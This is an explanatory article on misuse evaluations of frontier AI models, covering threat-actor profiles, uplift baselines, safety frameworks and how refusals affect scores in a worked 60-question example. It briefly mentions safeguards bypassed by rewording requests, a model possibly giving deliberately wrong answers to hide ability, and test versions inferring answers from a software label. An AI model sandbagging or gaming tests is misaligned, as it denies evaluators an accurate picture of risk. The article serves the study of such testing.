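# Misuse evaluation of AI models: what a determined misuser could obtain, and why testing must grow stricter with capability

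## What is a misuse evaluation, and why does it set aside what a product is for?

A misuse evaluation tests what harm a person with bad intent could do with an artificial intelligence (AI) model, whatever the product around the model is for. The companies that train the most capable models run these tests, as do government institutes and independent research groups. Testers may ask a model a long list of laboratory questions or have it attack a practice computer network. They may also give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a task. They want to learn how much closer the model would bring someone to causing serious harm.

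The tests mostly concern general-purpose models, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Developers often call the work "dangerous capability evaluation". Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, uses the名称 "frontier capability assessments" (*Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025) for procedures that determine whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Both labels can also cover dangers that need no human wrongdoer, such as a model that deceives its operators. Misuse is narrower, because it requires intent. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines misuse risk as the risk that somebody will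 deliberately use a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents.

### A tutor and the model beneath it

A company might sell schools a chemistry tutor built on a general-purpose model, renting access to the model from a large developer. The company adds lesson plans, a friendly screen and a standing instruction to stick to homework. Before launch, it tests whether the tutor explains things correctly, leads pupils towards an answer instead of handing it over, keeps their data private and responds sensibly to a child who writes in distress. These tests are based on the product's intended purpose, which is the use for which a provider designs and offers it. Some laws attach duties to this term. The testers picture a pupil, perhaps a bored or mischievous one.

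A misuse evaluation tests the model itself rather than the product built on it. The model behind a school tutor can write software, summarise research papers and plan a project as readily as it can balance an equation. Evaluators therefore consider what someone who wants to misuse the model could do with it, not how well it tutors. A school's tests could show that the tutor works well without revealing that the model could help a criminal break into a company's network.

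*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a similar distinction. One kind of test examines whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended; the other examines what the model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second, because the reliability that product testers look for may also make it more useful to a malicious user.

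### Why purpose is a poor guide

Bengio and colleagues report that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. The tutoring company knows what its product is for, but the developer that rents out the model may have customers in dozens of trades. According to NIST, one of the field's main difficulties is that models end up in domains and systems their developers never expressly considered. Products built on a model can inherit its misuse risks. Testing each product against its own purpose would miss the person who ignores the tutor and goes to the developer's general chat service.

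Useful and harmful skills also overlap, often completely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says that the biological ability that unlocks discoveries and cures can also lower the barriers to making a weapon, and that the ability that protects computer systems can also help attack them. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems built for defence found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. An attacker would want only the ability to find vulnerabilities. The same problem arises in a milder form with the chemistry tutor. A good tutor must explain an unfamiliar procedure to a beginner and work out where the beginner went wrong, and biosecurity specialists worry about this kind of help when the beginner has a harmful project.

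According to CSIS, a skill, however impressive, becomes dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Evaluators therefore have to choose which skills to test by working backwards from the harm.

The tutor's terms of use may forbid anything but schoolwork, and most pupils will comply, but a misuser by definition does not. NIST distinguishes breaking into a developer's systems to reach a model from misusing legitimate access, and it counts violations of the terms of service as the latter. A misuse evaluation can't assume that users will follow the terms, because it is meant to measure what someone who breaks them could obtain.

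A product's purpose still matters to misuse risk, and NIST accepts that the choice of setting and use can change that risk. A tutor that only verified schools can open, that rejects questions outside the syllabus and records what people ask, is less useful to a criminal than an open chat window. But the protection comes from these restrictions, which evaluators can test, and not from the product's description. The restrictions also apply only to that product. If a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run, a user can run it without any product's restrictions.

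### Capability, access and risk

Three quantities easily run together in discussions of test results.

The first is what the model can do without safeguards, the measures that stop or catch misuse. These include training a model to refuse, automatic filters (classifiers), monitoring and limits on access. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate everything an adversary could extract. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a similar step, inherent risk assessment, which examines a model's capabilities without mitigations. These tests measure potential. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, states in its definition that dangerous capability does not measure realised harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and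 what filters are applied to its output.

The model behind the chemistry tutor may be able to produce a great deal of information that users cannot obtain from the released tutor. The size of this gap depends on how well the safeguards work. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle, and that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply when someone rewords them. It therefore suggests testing at several levels: with the safeguards off, with them on, and again once the model is built into a finished product.

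The third quantity is risk in the world, which NIST defines as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. The model is only one factor in this risk, because serious harm usually requires somebody to complete a chain of tasks, and the model may help with only a few of them. The rest can require equipment, materials or money, and controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model does. CSIS observes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. The misuser may also have had good tools already, so evaluators try to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is possible without it.

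Confusing these quantities leads people to underestimate or overestimate the danger. A reporter who puts a forbidden question to the tutor and gets a refusal has learned a little about what users can obtain and almost nothing about what the model knows. A developer whose model gets an expert-level score on a biology test has measured potential, but the score does not show that an attack is likely. No test measures the risk in the world directly, so developers have to argue for an estimate of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Risk Reports in which the company explains how capabilities, possible routes to harm and protective measures fit together, then assesses the overall level of risk. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Its term for the risk left after mitigation, "residual risk", combines the last two quantities, since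 Google judges it partly by how well safeguards work and partly by what other public models already offer and how often related events have happened.

Measuring a model's ability without safeguards first is practical because, if the model cannot help with a harmful task even then, its developer need not prove that any safeguard works. Companies could rely on that argument for some years. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but would be soon. During 2025, several companies could no longer make this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

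### Which harms developers test for

Most developers test whether their models could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They often add radiological and nuclear weapons, grouping the four weapon types as CBRN, and many also test whether models can act autonomously or speed up AI research. There is less agreement on what else to test. Google tests for large-scale harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. NIST's draft also covers harms lower on the scale of severity, including sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

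OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm very high: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability most closely when the risk meets five conditions:

- somebody can trace a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe in the sense just given;
- the outcome is new, in that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with earlier tools;
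- the harm strikes at once or nobody can remedy it.

The last condition is the main reason developers test for these harms before release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. Where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment against thresholds set in advance. A company can tighten its filters after seeing many attempted frauds, but doing so after an epidemic would be too late to prevent the harm.

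This choice has drawbacks. The same World Internet Conference report identifies crime, false information and disruption of critical systems as the most pressing present harms, and much of that falls far below OpenAI's bar. Because a danger must also be measurable, developers may track a grave one less closely if they cannot study it. OpenAI gives nuclear weapons a lower tier of attention partly because the relevant expertise is classified, so nobody can examine the question fully outside a classified setting.

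### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most advanced models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Its core is usually what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment, a promise to add certain protections if a model has a certain ability. The "if" part is a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit evaluation group, describes these thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new, robust mitigations.

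Developers define thresholds by what a model could help people do. Anthropic has one for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI has two levels. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and calls for adequate safeguards before release. "Critical" covers abilities that open a qualitatively new route to severe harm, and calls for safeguards during development.

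Test results don't come in those terms, so developers need a way to relate scores to thresholds. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold. A group of its senior staff then weighs all the evidence. Google sets alert thresholds that are meant to be triggered before a model reaches the level that matters.

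If-then commitments give less guidance when it is uncertain whether their condition has been met, as happened with OpenAI's model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity; earlier models had reached only High. It moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes a series of actions with tools) and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The 2025 text of the framework calls more bluntly for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the company had not found that Astra had reached that level, only that its tests could not exclude it.

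The frameworks also differ in how much they commit companies to do. Among the policies of twelve companies, METR found that eight included conditions for halting development plans and only seven included provisions on elicitation, the effort to make a model show its full ability in a test.

### Early history

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to outside specialists, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, and asked them to probe for dangerous behaviour. Later that year, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed a general scheme for evaluating extreme risks. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, the results of dangerous capability tests would inform decisions about building larger models under this scheme. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness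 Framework that December. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks of this kind. Some governments have since put the idea into law, while Anthropic, one of the first developers to adopt it, has loosened its own promise. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

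## Who is the misuser that evaluators have in mind?

Capability thresholds are based on how much a model could help a misuser, so their meaning depends on who the misuser is. A "determined misuser" might be an angry student with a few spare days or a government laboratory with paid staff. The student could learn a lot from a model and still be far from building a weapon, while the laboratory might need help with only one step. Evaluators use the term "threat actor" for the kind of person or group they assume will attempt the misuse. They need to specify that actor's skill, money, time and organisation to design a test that shows whether the model helps enough to matter.

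The threat actor is part of a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm and how. Evaluators then try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Evaluators choose the people and the comparison tools before the test begins, and either choice can change the result.

### From a profile to a test

Suppose a model completes a difficult task in 2 of every 100 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.98^*k*, or about 10 per cent for five tries and 87 per cent for a hundred. Zhang (2026) asks which of these counts better reflects an actor's time and money in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Five tries may be fair for somebody who gives up after an evening, but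 not for a funded group with months to work. To benefit from a hundred tries, the misuser must also be able to recognise a success among the failures. This is often easy with software, which either runs or doesn't, but much harder with laboratory advice.

A misuser's budget also matters, because running a model for longer costs more. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that models succeeded at cyber tasks more often when testers let them process more text. A test that spends a few dollars on each task may therefore underestimate what a group with $100,000 could get from the model.

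The profile also determines who should take part. If evaluators are worried about a trained microbiologist, second-year undergraduates make poor stand-ins. They may fail at steps the microbiologist could do unaided, or benefit from explanations the microbiologist doesn't need. Zhang suggests supplying hints that represent what the actor already knows, so that the test measures only what the actor still lacks.

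Evaluators have to make similar decisions about tools, time and teamwork. A misuser who can use only a chat window calls for a different test from one who can retrain a model or build a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Participants who are new to the test environment may spend their first hours learning how it works, so a short session can understate what a patient person could do. Testing one volunteer gives little evidence of what a group could do by dividing up the work.

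Several developers promise realism on these points. Microsoft, for example, wants its elicitation effort to reflect the resources of real actors. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise unless the developer first describes the actor.

### How developers describe the actor

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI considers a novice and an expert. The novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and a model has High capability if it gives such a person meaningful help in creating a known threat. It has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the work itself on connected equipment without human intervention. This wording dates from April 2025, and Zhang found it still in force a year later.

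OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a user. A model reaches High if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Leaving out the user makes some sense because the operator's skill matters less when the model carries out most of the operation, though the operator's budget still affects how often the model can try.

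"Novice" means different people at different companies. Amazon refers to a "non-subject matter expert", which, read literally, could include a professor of physics. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. So two developers could both report that their models don't help novices after testing quite different groups.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". CB-1 applies to individuals and groups with a basic technical background, and it covers weapons that already exist. Anthropic recommends safeguards strong enough to stop single users and relatively small teams.

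CB-2 concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Under the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. It then considers whether the model would let that team complete the whole project without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to do.

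Anthropic has changed its description of this actor more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold about "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 its example was a moderately resourced team backed by experts, and on 26 May 2026 it adopted the test of whether a model could replace scarce specialists. Anthropic said it wanted to follow the threat model of concern more closely. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party record of policy changes, the company regards the revision as a clarification, not a substantive change.

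The newer definition is easier to test because it specifies the team's budget and qualifications, but it sets a harder question: whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, rather than whether it helps. A model could save an expert team months of work without replacing such a specialist. Anthropic reached almost exactly this finding about its model Mythos 5. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which reads much like the earlier threshold. In August, after Anthropic published a Risk Report using the new definition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that a model removing the need for scarce expertise was a reasonable main scenario, but worried about considering no other route.

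The definition also affects what counts as evidence, since a multiple-choice exam would be a poor way to find out whether a model can replace a leading specialist. Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, that judgement rested mostly on exercises with human participants, in which models failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

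In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors". It used this profile partly to decide how well to guard its models against theft, reasoning that the people likely to gain the most help with weapons were unlikely to match a cybercrime syndicate's ability to steal a model. Google has since published a 2026 edition, so this wording may be out of date.

Meta's framework of April 2026 has a longer scale, from small cells of people with low or moderate skill to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people. Zhang objects that labels of this kind don't specify what separates moderate skill from low skill, or how much money makes a group well resourced. Microsoft partly defines its labels by linking medium skill to a science or engineering education and expertise to a PhD in a related field. For part of its cyber testing, Meta describes the task instead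 of the person, in terms of what would take teams of human experts a month or more to find.

Magic, a small company that develops AI for writing software, published the most exact profile in July 2024. It imagined a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could turn this into a test specification almost directly, but it may not describe a likely attacker. Few undergraduates have $1 million, which is more than the September 11 attacks cost by Zhang's estimate (about $900,000 in 2026 money).

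### Zhang's survey and six attributes

These comparisons draw largely on Zhang's survey of the twelve frontier developers that had published safety policies by 21 April 2026. From each policy, Zhang extracted every description of a threat actor connected with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia gave none. Most of the CBRN descriptions concerned chemical and biological threats rather than radiological or nuclear ones. Most major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published no such descriptions, although they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

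Zhang proposes that developers describe every actor by six attributes and choose a level for each before testing begins. The attributes have 29 levels in all, and the extremes are as follows.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into an existing service | Extends what the field thought possible |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery and original ideas |
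| Organisation | One to four people doing everything | An institution of 100 or more that outlasts its members |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, specialised facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | More than six months |

Separate ratings are useful because a person can be strong in some respects and weak in others. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone with very little money but has several months and access to a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five with moderate funds, rented infrastructure and a few days, who know little about their targets. Both might pass as "moderately capable". Zhang would test whether a model can help the researcher plan, since the researcher already has much of the relevant knowledge, and whether it can fill gaps in the criminals' knowledge.

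Some of the levels rest on records of past attacks. Zhang based the money levels partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time levels draw on 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates and on records of how long intruders stayed inside computer networks before anyone noticed them, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that preparation before an attack and time spent inside a network are different things, and treats both as rough proxies. Nearly all of these records also come from people who had no capable AI model, and having one may reduce the time or money an attack requires.

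The scale is also hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer products, but gives them a skill rating that the taxonomy reserves for people who run their own models. The criminal group's rating is likewise one level above its description. Developers would probably make similar mistakes. An outsider can at least notice them in a written profile, but not in a phrase like "sophisticated actor".

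### Help compared with what?

An uplift measurement depends on the baseline as well as the actor. OpenAI measures help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", before the public had capable chatbots. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023. Help that those models could already give would count towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

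The choice of baseline can determine whether a developer has to add safeguards. Suppose 5 per cent of novices can complete a task with 2021 tools, 20 per cent with last year's best public model and 25 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over last year's model. A developer that promised safeguards for any increase above 10 points would need them if it used the 2021 baseline, but not if it used last year's.

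OpenAI faced the choice of baseline when it prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for release in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, and that leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The release added little marginal risk relative to those rival open-weight models, though it would have looked like a large advance over the AI tools of 2021.

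A recent baseline suits a decision about a single release, because withholding one model achieves little if people can download an equivalent. But it also lets every developer justify a release by citing other developers' models. If each new model adds five points to what is already public, no company ever exceeds a ten-point threshold, even though the total keeps rising. Comparing against a fixed baseline measures the total, but attributes to the newest model help that older ones already give. A fixed baseline is also difficult to reproduce, because evaluators usually give the comparison group ordinary internet search, and search engines now often include answers written by AI, so volunteers can't easily search as they would have in 2021.

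The baseline also depends on the actor. A specialist with a laboratory already has abilities that a student lacks, so the model can add less on routine steps and perhaps more on a rare obstacle. Zhang writes that developers who assume different adversaries are in effect "measuring a delta against a different zero". The same uplift figure from two companies can therefore mean different things.

### What recorded misuse suggests about skill

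Developers mostly write these profiles from theory, but they also see some real attempts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the person's apparent intent and skill, the model's ability to provide the help they wanted, and the actual or possible consequences.

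An account's skill rating was a weak guide to the rest of its risk score. When the researchers removed the skill rating from the score and compared it with what remained, the correlation was 0.28, which means the two measures shared about 8 per cent of their variation. The number of different techniques an account used was no better a guide. The highest-risk accounts stood out for using the model for work inside networks they had already entered, and not only for preparation. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as the highest-scoring operation, but its operators had built software that let the model carry out several stages on its own.

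The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model in live operations, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

These results don't show that skill has stopped mattering. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's own model, grade each person's skill from their requests and use of tools. Those grades may be wrong, because an expert can write careless requests and a beginner can copy good ones. The rest of the score is partly Anthropic's assessment of what could have happened, so skill could correlate weakly with it and still correlate strongly with successful attacks.

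Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes suspected state-backed groups, profit-seeking criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier, and it no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is responsible. Evaluators therefore have less reason to assume that an unskilled person will use unsophisticated methods in a cyberattack, since a beginner may now have access to software that supplies much of the missing skill.

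Both collections are biased samples. Guru and colleagues included only those accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to classify. For the September report, Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and warned that they weren't typical. Both collections also include only people who used Anthropic's models and were caught, so they leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers and those who hid their purpose well enough to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If skilled misusers escape detection more often, these samples could make skill seem less important than it is.

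The record also lags behind the models now being tested. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models. The findings about skill come from cyberattacks, where a model can often do the work itself, but somebody trying to make a biological weapon still has to handle materials and equipment.

The biological cases in the September report are still a reason to look beyond the novice. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the people involved were scientific researchers who used the models to develop such weapons. The radio station WDBO more cautiously described unnamed actors attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. If they were trained scientists, they fit neither of the usual profiles. They knew more than the beginner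 in CB-1, and neither account suggests they had the millions of dollars that Anthropic imagines for CB-2. Zhang's graduate researcher, who has training, a laboratory and hardly any money, may be closer to the people evaluators should recruit for their tests.

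## How do evaluators estimate the most a misuser could get from a model?

After choosing a threat actor, evaluators have to estimate how much that actor could get from the model. A quick trial isn't enough, because a model may fail at a task when asked a single question in a chat window, then succeed when it can search the web, run programs and work for an hour. If testers put less effort into elicitation than a misuser would, they will underestimate what the misuser could do.

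### OpenAI's standard

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI designs its pre-release tests to come close to the "full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". OpenAI wants to know what that adversary could obtain at the high end of the effort it expects from them, which may be less than its own engineers could obtain.

OpenAI tests models at their highest-capability settings. Many current models let users choose how long the model reasons before answering, so a test at the shortest setting could miss abilities that any customer can get by paying for longer reasoning.

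The company also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses test questions on safety grounds. This may require a separate variant, which evaluators usually call a helpful-only model. Developers keep these models in-house or share them only with selected outside testers.

Evaluators also give the model the best scaffold available at the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI gave Astra a programming environment and web search for one test of biological prediction. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each problem and credited every stage Astra reached in any attempt.

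Finally, OpenAI matches the test to the access that users will have. If it intends to publish a model's parameters, it should test what further training could add, because users can then do that training themselves. If it lets customers retrain a model that it previously offered only as a finished service, it may need to assess the model again, because the earlier findings may no longer apply.

These rules leave much to the judgement of OpenAI's staff. The company doesn't specify which scaffold counts as the best, or how long testers should spend looking for a better one. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework omits the details of the capability tests.

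The rules may also change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would extend the framework and warned that the risks of testing models internally grow with their capability. A capable model with few refusals and good tools is roughly what a misuser would want.

### Why a refusal is not evidence of inability

When a model refuses a request, testers learn how it responded on that occasion, but not whether it could have answered.

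Suppose a model answers six of ten test questions correctly and refuses the other four. A tester who marks refusals as wrong will give it 60 per cent. If the developer then trains it to refuse two of the questions it used to get right, the score falls to 40 per cent, although the model may know as much as before. A developer could bring any model below a danger threshold this way, but the low score would mean little once somebody found a way around the refusals.

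The Frontier Model Forum's reason for keeping low-refusal models for testing is that ordinary safety training hides abilities that even people with few resources can currently reach. The Forum says this reasoning holds at least until developers make their safeguards much harder to get around.

Anthropic uses such models too. When it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign by itself, Anthropic included a helpful-only version.

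A helpful-only model isn't a perfect substitute for the released one, because the training that removes refusals may also change other behaviour. OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on three new tests of biological prediction. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, and neither version crossed a threshold. The tests used fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so the released version probably had little reason to refuse. OpenAI's results table gives the released version's higher score for the third test.

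### A worked example with 60 questions

Testers who don't have a helpful-only model, or don't use it for a particular test, can adjust the score instead. OpenAI did this for a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover points where someone making a biological weapon would be held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing the work. OpenAI has never published the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

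The indicative threshold is 80 per cent, a baseline that OpenAI derived from experts' most common answers. Astra's raw score was 63.33 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions or given cautious, incomplete answers. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent.

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63.33 per cent. Its adjusted score of 90 per cent is equivalent to 54 correct answers. The difference is 16 questions that Astra didn't fully answer, and it got the remaining 6 wrong. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold.

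The verdict depends on how testers treat those 16 questions:

| Treatment of the 16 questions | Calculation | Score | Compared with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 ÷ 60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Assume random guesses, with one in four correct | 42 ÷ 60 | 70.0% | Below |
| Leave them out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86.4% | Above |
| Count them as correct | 54 ÷ 60 | 90.0% | Above |

OpenAI uses the last method and calls the result a conservative upper bound. If Astra had answered the 16 questions it refused, it could have gained at most 16 more correct answers. A refusal doesn't prove whether the model knows the answer. Astra would have reached the threshold by getting 10 of the 16 right. That seems likely, given that it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the refused questions may have been harder.

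SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which amounts to assuming that the model would have done equally well on them. The result is therefore an estimate, not an upper bound. If developers train models to refuse the most specialised questions, the score may overstate the model's ability.

OpenAI's method is safer when the main worry is missing a dangerous ability, but it is less informative the more a model refuses. A model that refused all 60 questions would get an adjusted score of 100 per cent, even if it knew nothing about biology. Differences in refusal rates also make it hard to compare models. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability.

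The upper bound also depends on finding all the refusals, which OpenAI looks for with automated probes. If a probe misses a refusal, the question counts as wrong and the adjusted score may be too low. The same happens if a model deliberately gives a wrong answer instead of refusing.

The tacit-knowledge test was one of four that OpenAI used for its High threshold in biology. On the other three, the adjustment added between 4 and 15 points but didn't change whether Astra exceeded the indicative threshold. Astra exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds with the adjustment and would have exceeded two without it. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. It might have done the same with only two results above the thresholds, particularly as earlier models had done about as well on the tacit-knowledge test after adjustment. OpenAI now thinks this test may be saturated, meaning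 that models score too high on it for the results to distinguish them, and is considering retiring it.

### Why developers call the result a lower bound

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. If a model solves a problem in a fair test, it can do so under those conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have given it the instructions, tools or time it needed.

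OpenAI's upper bound of 90 per cent is the most Astra could have scored in that particular test if it had answered every question. With a different scaffold or more time, Astra might get some of the 6 wrong answers right and score above 90 per cent without any change to the model. The lower-bound principle therefore still applies, because adjusting for what Astra withheld during the test doesn't account for what the testers failed to bring out.

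The 90 per cent score isn't a lower bound on ability either, because Astra might have been wrong on the questions it declined to answer. Even a raw score can be too high, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses when each question has only four options, and flaws in a test can reveal its answers. OpenAI is retiring a protein test partly because some interim versions of Astra inferred how many correct options each question had from a label in the test software.

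Since later users may get more from a model than its testers did, the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin below the level of concern, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a new full assessment once six months of elicitation improvements had accumulated, even for an existing model. Anthropic counted calendar months because it could not measure the improvements themselves.

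### What other developers have promised

Anthropic's elicitation rules have become less specific. Its first policy, in 2023, included numerical rules, such as using 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped these numbers in October 2024 because it had found that new research could make specific methods outdated, and it didn't think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

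The May 2025 version required Anthropic to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to judge what realistic attackers could do. Anthropic assumed that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the model, so it promised to test without safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. It also promised to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, further training and expert instructions. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

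The policy in force since July 2026 has no comparable rule. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish the evidence in its Risk Reports. It argues that AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The company still tests helpful-only models, but readers can no longer check a particular test against a written standard of effort.

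Google's inherent risk assessment, like OpenAI's standard, sets mitigations aside. Microsoft's promise of realistic effort is closer to Anthropic's 2025 rule. Meta's range of actors is so wide that no single level of elicitation could represent them all.

A company that estimates the most an adversary could extract from a model should report the best outcome of its strongest realistic attempt. Another company may reasonably report a lower figure for the same model if it tests what a typical attacker would achieve.

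Written policies are only a rough guide to practice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent overall and 17 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation. A company that adopted the best commitment on each criterion from any of the twelve would have scored only 39 per cent in that category. They criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. They assessed only what companies had written, so a developer with a vague policy may still test thoroughly. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their policies.

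### How much effort changes the results

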